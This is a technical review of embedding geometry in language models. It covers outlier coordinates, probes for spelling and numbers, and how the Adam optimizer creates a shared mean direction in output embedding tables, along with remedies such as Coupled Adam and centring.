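GPT-2's position embeddings hardly use coordinate 138, but its values vary a lot between tokens and are higher for more frequent ones. The normalisation before the feed-forward network amplifies it in many layers. GPT-2 could store how common a token is in this coordinate, but frequent tokens also tend to have shorter rows, so the same information is available elsewhere. The inspection didn't change the coordinate and rerun the model, so it can't show whether GPT-2 relies on it.

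Each learned gain in normalisation multiplies one coordinate, so a single gain can amplify a coordinate but not an arbitrary direction. Even so, one of the clearest divisions in the embedding table doesn't follow a coordinate. In the inspection's plot of the tokens along two of the table's main directions of variation, tokens that begin with a space formed one cluster and the rest formed another.

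### How one coordinate can dominate a cosine

The dot product in cosine similarity adds up one term, uᵢvᵢ, for each coordinate *i*, so one very large coordinate can outweigh all the others.

Suppose that a model has only three coordinates and that its final states in two contexts are

h₁ = (20, 1, 0), h₂ = (20, 0, 1).

Suppose a model's final hidden states in two contexts are (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 400/401, or about 0.998, but without the first coordinate it is 0. Now suppose the only candidates for the next token are "cat", with output embedding (0.5, 2, 0), and "dog", with (0.5, 0, 2). In the first context their scores are 12 and 10, which gives "cat" a probability of 88%. In the second they are 10 and 12, which gives it 12%. Setting the first coordinate of the hidden states to zero lowers every score by 10. Softmax depends only on the differences between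 scores, so neither prediction changes.

This works only because the two tokens have the same value in the first coordinate. If "cat" had a value of 0.6 there, the coordinate would add 2 points to its score relative to "dog" in both contexts. Setting the coordinate to zero would then cut the probability of "cat" from 98% to 88% in the first context and from 50% to 12% in the second. The size of a coordinate in the final state is therefore a poor guide to its effect, which also depends on how much the output embeddings differ in that coordinate.

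Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such coordinates in real models. In GPT-2's last layer, two random tokens from running text had an average cosine of 0.885. One coordinate contributed 76% of that average, and three contributed 97%. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average. They then set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed those probabilities. BERT showed a smaller mismatch between how much a coordinate contributed to the cosine and how much it affected predictions.

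The problem occurs mainly in hidden states. At GPT-2's embedding layer, the three coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine supplied only about 5% each, and removing the top five left the pattern of cosines nearly unchanged (r² = 0.996). RoBERTa was an exception. One coordinate supplied 73% of its average cosine, although that average was small (0.143). To correct for oversized coordinates, Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer of the four models.

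### When the oversized coordinates matter

In newer models, removing oversized coordinates often makes next-token prediction less accurate. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, had eight models predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They called a last-layer coordinate an outlier if its median size across the passages was in the top 1% of all values in that layer. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after they set its outliers to zero.

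| Model | Outliers | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But the outliers are at least eight standard deviations above the average size, so setting them to zero changes the final state far more than removing a few ordinary coordinates. A fairer control would remove enough ordinary coordinates to change the state by the same distance.

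The outliers mostly promote frequent tokens. When Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia's 36 outliers, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. When they removed the outliers, it predicted a wider range of tokens and frequent ones less often. In the output table, the outliers' values tend to correlate with token frequency. The 36 outliers add about as much to the scores of the tokens they promote as the other 5,084 coordinates together. In OPT, the outliers' contributions to these scores nearly cancel each other out, which may be why removing them has little effect.

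### First letters in GPT-J

Other kinds of information lie along directions that mix many coordinates. For example, suppose x₁ − x₂ is 1 for every token beginning with K and −1 for every other token, while x₁ ranges from −10 to 10. Neither coordinate alone identifies the K tokens, but the direction (1, −1) separates them perfectly from all other tokens.

MW and JB, in *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, looked for such directions in GPT-J's input table, whose rows have 4,096 entries. They trained 26 linear probes, one for each letter. A linear probe computes

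w · x + b

from a row x, and its weights w and b are adjusted until the result is positive for tokens that begin with the letter and negative for the rest. The weights w form a vector of the same length as the row, so they also define a direction. To identify a token's first letter, MW and JB chose the probe direction with the highest cosine to the token's row. This was correct for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens made up only of English letters. GPT-J itself named the first letter correctly for 96.7% of a large sample.

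The cosines were mostly very small. A row typically points slightly towards the direction for its token's first letter and slightly away from the other 25. The letter is easy to read from the row even though the row is nearly orthogonal to all 26 directions.

The 98.7% is probably too high an estimate for new tokens, because MW and JB scored the probes on the whole vocabulary, including the tokens used for training. With 4,096 weights, a probe can partly memorise which few tokens begin with a rare letter. In a related test, their linear probes for whether a token contains a given letter did better than earlier nonlinear ones only on J, Q, X and Z, which they saw as a possible sign of this memorisation.

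### Reading a direction and changing it

A probe shows that an outside classifier can extract information from a row, but not that the model uses the same direction. An intervention tests this by changing the row along that direction and checking whether the model's answers change.

MW and JB split each token's embedding into a part along the probe direction for the token's first letter and a part orthogonal to it. They subtracted the first part once, which leaves a cosine of zero to that direction, or twice, which makes the cosine negative. Then they prompted GPT-J again for the first letters of about 1,050 random tokens.

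| Times subtracted | Probes wrong (%) | GPT-J wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 25.6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 25.2 |

Removing the direction completely lowered GPT-J's accuracy by only about two percentage points. The probes can still be right after this removal too, since a cosine of zero is the highest of the 26 if the others are negative. But after the double subtraction the probes were nearly always wrong, while GPT-J was still right three times out of four. For many tokens MW and JB had to subtract about five times the original component before the answer changed, and for a few even 29 times was not enough.

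GPT-J must therefore have other ways to find the first letter. The changed row still differs from every other token's row, so later layers could use it to identify "peace" and retrieve its first letter, P. The row may also contain related information, such as how the word sounds.

Adding a direction gives stronger evidence that GPT-J uses it. MW and JB took 100 tokens and added the probe direction for a wrong letter to each token's embedding, trying three letters per token. GPT-J output the added letter in 94% of cases, and in 98% when they made all the added vectors the same length. A large change in a random direction might cause errors, but it would rarely make the model output one particular letter out of 26.

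The added vectors were about 0.6 long. Adding an orthogonal vector of that length to a row of length 2 gives a new row whose cosine similarity with the old one is 0.96. So a change that barely affects cosine similarity was enough to replace the first letter.

GPT-J could usually still define a word after the component for its first letter was subtracted from its embedding. For "hatred", subtracting twice the component changed the model's answer for the first letter from H to A, but the definition remained "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" up to ten times the component. At 40 times, it had become "a person who is not a member of a particular group". *Mapping the semantic void* describes the same decline when embeddings move far enough in any random direction, so the loss of meaning comes from the distance rather than the letter.

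### Spelling in other input tables

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested probes on tokens left out of training, using lowercase tokens of at least five letters from four models. For Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the probes got the first letter right more than 80% of the time but did worse with each later letter. For Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, the probes did poorly even on the first letter.

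These probes were small nonlinear networks, because a linear probe couldn't extract the letters at all. That is hard to reconcile with the GPT-J results. The difference could come from the models, the sets of tokens, or the fact that GPT-J's probes were scored on tokens they had seen in training. Training linear probes on part of GPT-J's vocabulary and testing them on the rest would test the last explanation.

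Even the 80% may overstate how generally the rows encode letters. Related words such as "nation" and "national" have similar rows and the same first letter, so a probe trained on one can classify the other correctly without learning a general feature for N. Holding out whole word families for testing would remove this advantage.

Llama 3 8B spells tokens much more accurately than probes can recover spelling from its input embeddings. Given three examples, it spelled 94.4% of the tokens without a mistake. When Hiraoka and Inui probed the model's internal states as it spelled, probe accuracy rose sharply about 45% of the way through the layers and was nearly perfect by the end. The input embedding identifies the token, and the layers seem to supply most of its letters from information learned in training. Even so, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding character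 information to token embeddings improved models of several sizes, including on tests that have little to do with spelling.

### Numbers on circles

Numbers are a useful test of probing because their correct order is known. In several recent models, each integer from 0 to 999 is a single token. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tried to read these integers from the input embedding tables of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models.

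A probe that treated a number's value as a weighted sum of its embedding's coordinates did worse than one based on waves. A pair of waves places the numbers on a circle, as in the models that learned modular addition. If the waves repeat every 10 numbers, 3, 13 and 23 share a point, so the circle gives the last digit. Circles with longer periods distinguish numbers that end in the same digit. Each circle takes two directions in the embedding space, and several circles together can identify every number.

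The wave-based probe reduced each row to 100 dimensions and compared the result with wave patterns for all 1,000 numbers. It was nearly always right on numbers left out of training. It got none right when Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the rows among the numbers or replaced them with random vectors, so the probe had not just memorised the table. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the same kind of probe also works well on the later layers of six models.

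The exception was OLMo 2 32B, where the wave-based probe did poorly even though the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A probe can fail even when the information is present, because it is designed to detect the wrong pattern.

Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings of the four tokens that the probe misread in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999) until it read them correctly. The model's error rate on additions involving those tokens fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that the model uses the pattern, but four tokens is a very small sample.

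Number embeddings can contain a wave with period 10 even when a linear probe can't recover a number's last digit from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined. The same waves appear in the raw frequencies of numbers in text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, linear probes for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings and about 0 on the LSTM's, although the LSTM's wave with period 10 was stronger.

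A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose each number is placed at r + Bm, where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and m is half the number, rounded down. If B = 0, all even numbers lie at 0 and all odd numbers at 1, so one threshold separates them. If B = 10, the numbers from 0 to 5 lie at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. The average odd number is still 1 higher than the average even one, so the wave is as strong as before, but no threshold separates the two groups because numbers within each group are now much further apart than the two averages.

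The transformer and the LSTM differed in architecture, but the optimizer and the training text also matter. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in a transformer's training text with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurred overall, the waves remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce the waves, while the groups that the probes separate also depend on the contexts in which numbers occur.

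### Removing half the coordinates

*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested six text encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector for search or classification. Removing a random half of the coordinates usually lowered performance on 26 tasks by less than 10%. If the information lay in a few coordinates, this should often have destroyed it. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) similarly found only slight losses after keeping the first quarter of the coordinates.

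These vectors represent whole texts and come from the last layer, not from an input table, so no later layer processes what is left of them.

Takeshita and colleagues tested whether outliers, correlated coordinates or a narrow spread of directions could explain the result, and found no strong link. They propose that many coordinates are harmful. In the encoder E5-large, removing any one of 430 of the 1,024 coordinates slightly raised the average score on classification tasks. But removing a single coordinate changed that score by only about 0.0002. If most coordinates have almost no effect, chance alone would make many look harmful. Choosing the harmful coordinates on some datasets and removing them on others would be a better test.

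Removing half of the final state and the matching half of the output table lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU only from 71.8% to 70.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 68.1% to about 58%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both models fell from about 76% to below 5%. MMLU requires a choice among four answers, whereas one wrong token can ruin a maths solution. If the removal made only 3% of tokens wrong, a 100-token solution would be free of errors just 5% of the time.

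In a third test, SQuAD 2.0, about 50.07% of the questions have no answer in the text, so a model that never answers scores about 50.07. Both models scored 50.07 after losing either half. That is close to their full scores of 51.87 and 50.12, but it doesn't show that they could still answer questions.

### Many coordinates, few directions

Information can survive the loss of many coordinates and still lie along only a few directions. Suppose that a direction w of length 1 has entries of similar size in every coordinate, and that a vector contains *s* times w plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Its dot product with w is *s* on average, with noise of σ. If only a fraction *f* of the coordinates remain, the signal is *fs* and the noise is σ√f, so the ratio of signal to noise becomes

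√f × s/σ.

Removing a random half of the coordinates lowers the ratio by 29%, which does little harm if the signal was already clear. If a single coordinate held the signal, the same removal would destroy it half the time. Bochkov's inputs are an extreme case, because they lie in only 16 dimensions but would keep about 64 copies of each bit.

The results for text encoders are therefore evidence against storage in a few coordinates, but they don't show how many directions the information occupies. For input rows, the best evidence comes from letters and numbers, which lie along directions or circles that mix many coordinates. GPT-J could usually name the first letter even without the direction for it, so those directions are not the only source of the information. The coordinates with a recognisable role, such as GPT-2's coordinate 138 and the outliers in newer models, mostly reflect how frequent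 a token is.

A direct test would compare two ways of removing half the dimensions of GPT-2's input embeddings, either setting 384 random coordinates to zero or removing 384 random orthogonal directions that each mix all 768 coordinates. If single coordinates have no special role, both should raise the model's loss by about the same amount. If a few coordinates matter a great deal, the increase in loss should vary much more between random draws of coordinates than between random draws of directions, depending on how many of those few are removed.

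## The direction that all output embeddings share

In the example with "cat" and "dog", a coordinate with the same value in both output embeddings could not change a prediction. The same is true of a direction that mixes many coordinates, if both embeddings have the same component along it. Trained output tables usually contain a large shared direction, the mean of all their rows, which can account for most of the cosine similarity between rows. It comes from an interaction between the softmax function and the Adam optimizer.

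### Why the gradients cancel

The loss for one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token *t* that actually came next:

L = −log pₜ = −sₜ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Raising the score sₖ slightly changes this loss at the rate pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Since sₖ = uₖ · h, the gradient for the output row of token *k* is

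∂L/∂uₖ = (pₖ − yₖ) h.

The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the values of yₖ. The gradients therefore cancel over the vocabulary:

Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) h = (1 − 1) h = 0.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third one comes next. Their gradients are 0.5*h*, 0.3*h* and −0.8*h*. Plain gradient descent moves the third row towards *h* by as much as it moves the first two away in total, so the mean row doesn't change.

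*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) uses this fact to correct an earlier explanation of the shared direction. Each prediction pushes all rows but one away from *h*, and researchers had attributed the shared direction to these pushes, which they called the "common enemy effect". But the many small pushes exactly balance the one large pull of the remaining row toward *h*. Momentum preserves this balance because it is only a weighted sum of past gradients.

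### How Adam moves the mean

Adam's first step depends on little more than the sign of each gradient entry. In the three-token example with learning rate η, a positive entry of *h* moves the three rows by −η, −η and +η in that coordinate, so their mean moves by −η/3. In a real vocabulary, most tokens are absent from any one batch, so most rows move in the same direction, roughly opposite to the average final state.

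The imbalance persists after the first step. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that Adam's running average of squared gradients is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. Adam divides each update by the square root of this average, so a token 10,000 times rarer than another gets an update about 100 times larger for a gradient of the same size. This amplifies the small pushes on rare tokens more than the pulls on common ones, so the two no longer cancel.

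Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, derived the exact change. If Adam multiplies the momentum mₖ of token *k* by the factor dₖ in some coordinate, one step moves the mean row in that coordinate by

−η × Cov(dₖ, mₖ),

where the covariance is taken over the vocabulary. It is zero when every token has the same factor. Kar confirmed this on a small classifier with 512 classes. Plain gradient descent, Shampoo and Muon (two optimizers that rescale whole matrices) left the mean row fixed to within rounding error, while Adam moved it by 0.66. According to Shah (2026), in *Ember*, developers still generally use Adam for the token tables, even in models such as DeepSeek V4 that use Muon for other layers.

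### A shift that changes no prediction

Now add the same vector *a* to every output row. Each score rises by a · h, and the softmax function cancels the increase:

exp(sₖ + a · h) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + a · h) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) = pₖ.

The gradient that flows back into the layers, Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) uₖ, also stays the same, because the added terms sum to (1 − 1)a = 0. Kar points out that in a model with separate input and output tables and no weight decay, the shift would leave every prediction and every other parameter unchanged throughout training, apart from rounding.

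Adding the same vector to every output embedding can completely change the cosines between them. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1. Adding (0, 10) to both gives (1, 10) and (−1, 10), which have a cosine of 0.98, but the difference between the two tokens' scores stays the same for every final state.

The average pairwise cosine has a simple relation to the mean row μ. The average dot product over all pairs of rows is

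(1/V²) Σⱼ Σₖ uⱼ · uₖ = μ · μ = |μ|².

If all rows have the same length ℓ, their average cosine is (|μ|/ℓ)², where μ is the mean row. This average includes each row paired with itself, which makes almost no difference in a large vocabulary. If the mean row is 0.82 times as long as a typical row, the average cosine is about 0.67, even if the rows are otherwise unrelated.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.518 between the output embeddings and their mean, which implies an average cosine of at least 0.27 between pairs of embeddings. The study therefore subtracts this mean before using the embeddings to interpret attention heads.

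### The Coupled Adam experiment

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk removed the imbalance with Coupled Adam, an optimizer that gives all tokens the same scaling by averaging the squared-gradient estimates over the vocabulary, separately for each coordinate. It changes only the updates to the embeddings. They trained GPT-2-style models with up to 760 million parameters on web text, using three random seeds per setting. They then did single runs of larger models with a more modern architecture.

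The table gives results for standard Adam first and Coupled Adam second. The last column is the correlation between the cosines of word pairs and human ratings of their similarity or relatedness, averaged over four sets of ratings.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Test loss | Length of mean row ÷ average row length | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 5B | 2.95 / 2.93 | 0.67 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.56 |
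| 355M | 10B | 2.86 / 2.83 | 0.74 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.57 |
| 355M | 20B | 2.79 / 2.75 | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.57 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 2.433 / 2.448 | 0.45 / 0.03 | 0.53 / 0.66 |
| 1.3B | 105B | 2.278 / 2.277 | 0.43 / 0.09 | 0.52 / 0.67 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 2.257 / 2.273 | 0.40 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.66 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 2.131 / 2.129 | 0.41 / 0.14 | 0.54 / 0.67 |

For a model with 355 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam raised the correlation between cosine similarity and human judgements of meaning from 0.05 to 0.57. It lowered the loss only from 2.79 to 2.75, which raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 4%. The model trained with standard Adam therefore predicted text nearly as well, even though its cosine similarities had almost no relation to human judgements.

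The results for standard Adam alone also show this. With more training data, the 355M model's loss improved from 2.95 to 2.79, but the correlation between its cosine similarities and human ratings fell from 0.16 to 0.05.

Better cosines can also accompany a worse model. In a separate comparison with 125 million parameters and 5 billion tokens, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embeddings with plain gradient descent plus momentum instead of standard Adam. The mean row stayed close to zero, and the correlation was 0.45 rather than 0.15. But the loss was higher, at 3.17 compared with 3.14, even after they had searched for the best learning rate.

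Coupled Adam helped the larger models less. It raised the loss slightly when the amount of data was close to the usual recommendation for the model's size, and lowered it by only 0.001 or 0.002 with four times as much data. Such small differences between single runs could easily be due to chance. The shared direction was also weaker in these models under standard Adam, perhaps because they were trained with batches five times as large, and so with fewer steps for the same amount of data.

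### Why the shift can hide word similarity

A shared direction of equal size in every row would not reduce the correlation with human ratings at all. Suppose that each row has length 1 and a component *a* along the shared direction. If the remaining parts of two rows have a cosine of *c*, the full rows have a cosine of

a² + (1 − a²)c.

With a = 0.82, this squeezes the range from −1 to 1 into 0.34 to 1. But it preserves the order of the pairs, and correlation does not depend on scale, so centring such a table would change the cosines without changing their correlation with the ratings.

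The shared direction distorts cosine comparisons when tokens contain different amounts of it. For example, the rows of two unrelated rare words with a = 0.9 and c = 0 have a cosine of 0.81. Two common near-synonyms with a = 0.5 and c = 0.7 have a cosine of only 0.775, so the unrelated pair looks more similar.

In the 355M model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation between row length and token frequency was −0.65 under standard Adam and 0.78 under Coupled Adam. Rare tokens probably had longer rows under standard Adam because they had moved further along the shared direction.

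So the low correlation of 0.05 does not show whether the standard table had lost information about word meaning. The comparison with Coupled Adam cannot settle this, because Coupled Adam also changes how far each row moves in every other direction. Subtracting the mean row from the standard table and recomputing the correlation would show how much of the difference comes from the shift alone. A useful second test would be to remove each row's whole component along the mean direction, because subtracting the same vector from every row does not remove the differences between rows in that direction.

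### Why Coupled Adam lowers the loss

If a common shift changes no prediction, it is not obvious why preventing it should lower the loss. This may be because all these models use the same table for input and output embeddings. Shifting the output embeddings then also adds the same vector to every input embedding, and the softmax does not cancel that change.

Kar found another possible reason in how Adam treats individual rare tokens. A rare token's score gets a small push down at almost every step and a large push up when the token occurs. Adam's estimate of the gradient size jumps when the token occurs and then decays. Adam therefore divides the large upward push by a large number and the later downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers, so the score settles too low.

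Kar solved a simplified case exactly. It uses RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and a token that occurs once every *N* steps. When *N* is large, the ratio of the probability the model learns to the token's true frequency approaches

κ / (2(exp(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = N(1 − β₂).

The setting β₂ makes the estimate of gradient size decay over about 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 20 steps when β₂ = 0.95. A token that occurs once every 20 steps then gets about 77% of its true frequency, and one that occurs once every 100 steps gets 22%. When the tokens occurred at random times, the very rare ones got even less than the formula predicts.

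Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data whose true probabilities were known. When trained with Adam, the model gave the rarest tokens a geometric average of about a fifteenth of their actual frequency. The figure was 84% with Coupled Adam and 80% with plain gradient descent with momentum. Gradient descent doesn't have this bias, so its shortfall comes from unfinished training, and Coupled Adam's shortfall was about the same. Centring the embedding table would not remove the bias, because the bias changes the differences between token scores and centring leaves them unchanged.

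Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also used β₂ = 0.95, with batches of about 100,000 tokens in the smaller models. Any token rarer than one in two million then occurs less than once every 20 steps. The bias could therefore explain part of Coupled Adam's advantage in those models, and why that advantage was weaker with larger batches. This is untested, and Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large language models.

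*Ember* gives further reason to doubt that a fixed mean is what lowers the loss. Shah's Ember optimizer scales each row according to the size of that row's gradients, so it does not meet Kar's condition for keeping the mean fixed. In Pythia-410M models with separate tables, it still beat a tuned Adam by 0.080 nats on one dataset and 0.088 on another. Ember uses β₂ = 0.999, which should make the rare-token bias much smaller.

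### Centring the output table during training

The shared direction still has one effect in untied models, because computers round numbers. The average score over the vocabulary is μ · h, so if the mean row grows and lines up with the final states, all scores can become very large together. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, connect this to *output logit divergence*, a failure in which the scores grow until training breaks down.

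In their example, one token has a score of 128.5 and ten others have a score of 128. The first token's probability should be 14.2%. The 16-bit format common in training can only represent whole numbers at this size. If 128.5 is rounded to 128, the probability drops to 9.1%. With scores of 0.5 and 0, the rounding error would be negligible.

Their remedy is to subtract the mean row from every output row after each training step. A variant instead adds a small penalty on |μ|² to the loss. They trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, and measured how far the average loss across these rates exceeded the loss at the best one. For the largest model with separate tables, this excess was 0.41 without a remedy and 0.06 with centring. It was 0.11 with *z-loss*, a common penalty on the sum in the softmax function, and 0.07 with a cap on the scores.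 Models with tied tables gave similar results.

These models had no weight decay, and with separate tables, centring changes neither the predictions nor the gradients in exact arithmetic. The better stability must therefore come from smaller rounding errors. Two training runs could also make identical predictions and still have very different average cosines, just because the software centred the table in only one of them.

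### When only some rows share the shift

Softmax cancels a shift only if every output row receives the same one, and fine-tuning often shifts only some rows. When a model is fine-tuned on Korean text, for example, many English tokens never occur as the next token, so their output rows receive only small gradients that push them away from the final hidden states. Adam scales these gradients into nearly full-sized steps. The scores of the absent tokens then fall relative to the rest, which changes the model's predictions.

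In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) measured how much this contributes to forgetting, which they define as the rise in loss on the kinds of text the model already knew. They trained models from several families on 40 million tokens of Korean while freezing one group of parameters at a time. Freezing the output entries with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, without reducing what the models learned about Korean. Freezing entries with equally small gradients in the input table or the layers changed forgetting by less than 3%.

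In the models with separate tables, between 35% and 51% of the entries in the input table never received a gradient, while every entry in the output table received one. So when a token doesn't appear in the new text, its output row can still drift even though its input row gets no gradient.

Han and colleagues then slowed the drift by raising Adam's ε, a small constant that is normally 10⁻⁸, to 10⁻⁴ for the output table alone. Adam divides each update by the estimated gradient size plus ε, so this change cuts a typical output update to less than a thousandth of its size. It prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven models whose training was stable. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rise in loss fell from 0.63 to 0.20 nats. The benefit was less reliable in Pythia-410M, where it ranged from 5% to 47% across six seeds.

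The source of the forgetting depends on the new data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on English instructions, which contain few unfamiliar tokens, freezing the output table prevented less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward networks prevented 28% and 40%. Even with Korean instructions, freezing attention prevented 43% and 30%, so forgetting can also arise outside the output table.

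The drift is close to one-dimensional. In three models trained on Korean, a single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the squared displacement of the absent tokens' rows, compared with 3% to 13% for frequent tokens. In Qwen, this direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the direction Han and colleagues predicted from the average final state before training, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance.

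Partly removing this direction from the displacement after training undid less than 5% of the forgetting at best, and removing it completely made the models worse at Korean. Keeping the shared direction and removing the rest of the displacement made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. The paper proposes that the smaller part of the displacement compensates for the drift and protects the model's older abilities. Under this explanation, preventing the drift makes the compensation unnecessary, while removing the drift afterwards leaves the compensation with nothing to correct.

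The ablations are consistent with that explanation but don't show how the compensation works. They also show that the direction with the most movement isn't necessarily the one that matters most for a particular ability.

### A rival account based on gradient directions

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues offer a different explanation of anisotropy, one that does not depend on the optimizer. They suppose that the representations around a given token lie near a gently curved surface with few dimensions. A point at a small distance *t* from the centre then lies about *t* along the surface and only about *t*² off it (0.01 when *t* = 0.1).

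The gradient of a weight matrix is the error signal multiplied by the matrix's input, so larger components of the input produce larger updates. The layers therefore learn to depend mainly on directions along the surface. Bernas and colleagues argue that this dependence makes later gradients favour the same directions even more, until the representations concentrate in a few dimensions.

They tested this in ten models. In each, they found the main directions in which activations varied early in training and measured how much of the weight gradients lay along them. Early in training, these directions often contained at least ten times as much gradient energy as an equal number of perpendicular directions. The effect was usually weaker late in training. At the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6.

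A large ratio is weak support for the theory, because it would arise even without a curved surface. The gradient is a sum of error signals multiplied by inputs, and the chosen directions are the ones in which those inputs vary most, so even random error signals would produce larger gradients there. Shuffling the error signals among the token positions and repeating the measurement would show how much of the ratio reflects what the model is learning.

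The two accounts also explain different things. Bernas and colleagues subtract the mean activation before looking for directions, and their measure of anisotropy depends only on how unevenly vectors spread around their mean. Adam's shift moves the mean itself. An embedding table can have a large mean with an even spread around it, or a mean of zero with nearly all its variation in ten directions, so evidence for one account is not evidence against the other.

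### Which account fits which vectors

When output embeddings have a separate table, the Adam account completely explains why their mean shifts. Without weight decay or an extra penalty, plain gradient descent cannot move the mean row, and Kar's formula gives its exact movement under Adam. The Adam account does not explain how the rows spread around their mean, which depends on the text and on what the layers compute.

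The same account explains most of the shift in tied tables, because output gradients dominate their early training. Lopardo and colleagues found that giving the input gradients more weight made a tied table less like an output table, so the dominance of output gradients is one cause of the similarity. But the input gradients do not sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the mean of a tied table can move even under Coupled Adam. In the 2.6B model trained on the most data, the mean's length reached 14% of the average row length. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying is responsible. Training the model with separate tables would test this.

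The gradient-direction explanation is mainly about hidden states. It could apply to the embedding layer early in training, where Bernas and colleagues found a very strong effect in three Pythia models. Late in training, removing the chosen directions no longer made the gradients at that layer more even. They did not measure output rows in any of their tests.

Neither account explains the large mean row in GPT-J's input table, which is separate from its output table. The early update rule derived from next-token statistics suggests a cause. Commas, "the" and other common tokens follow almost every token fairly often, so training pushes nearly all input rows towards those tokens' output embeddings. If this is right, the mean input row should move early in training towards the frequency-weighted average of the output rows minus their plain average. Pythia's public checkpoints would be enough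 to test this.

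## Similarity and dimension measured across many open models

The strength of the shared direction varies widely between models, and two surveys of open models seem to differ on what is typical. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) computed the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in 13 models. The average was positive in every model, from 0.02 in RoBERTa base to 0.53 in DistilBERT. Guha did the same for 45 models and found that in most of them the cosines cluster tightly around zero.

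### Two surveys with no model in common

No model appears in both surveys. Luisto's models are older and their embeddings have at most 1,024 dimensions, while most of Guha's are recent and have more. Guha describes each embedding table by μ + 2σ, the mean of its pairwise cosines plus two standard deviations, and Luisto's figures allow the same calculation. For random vectors, μ + 2σ is 2/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

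| Model | Survey | Width | Tables | μ + 2σ | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base (uncased) | Luisto | 768 | tied | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 | Luisto | 768 | tied | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa base | Luisto | 768 | tied | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Guha | 2,048 | tied | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Guha | 2,560 | tied | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Guha | 5,376 | tied | 0.07 | 0.03 |
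| GPT OSS 20B | Guha | 2,880 | separate | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 3 30B A3B | Guha | 2,048 | separate | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Guha | 4,096 | separate | 0.06 | 0.03 |

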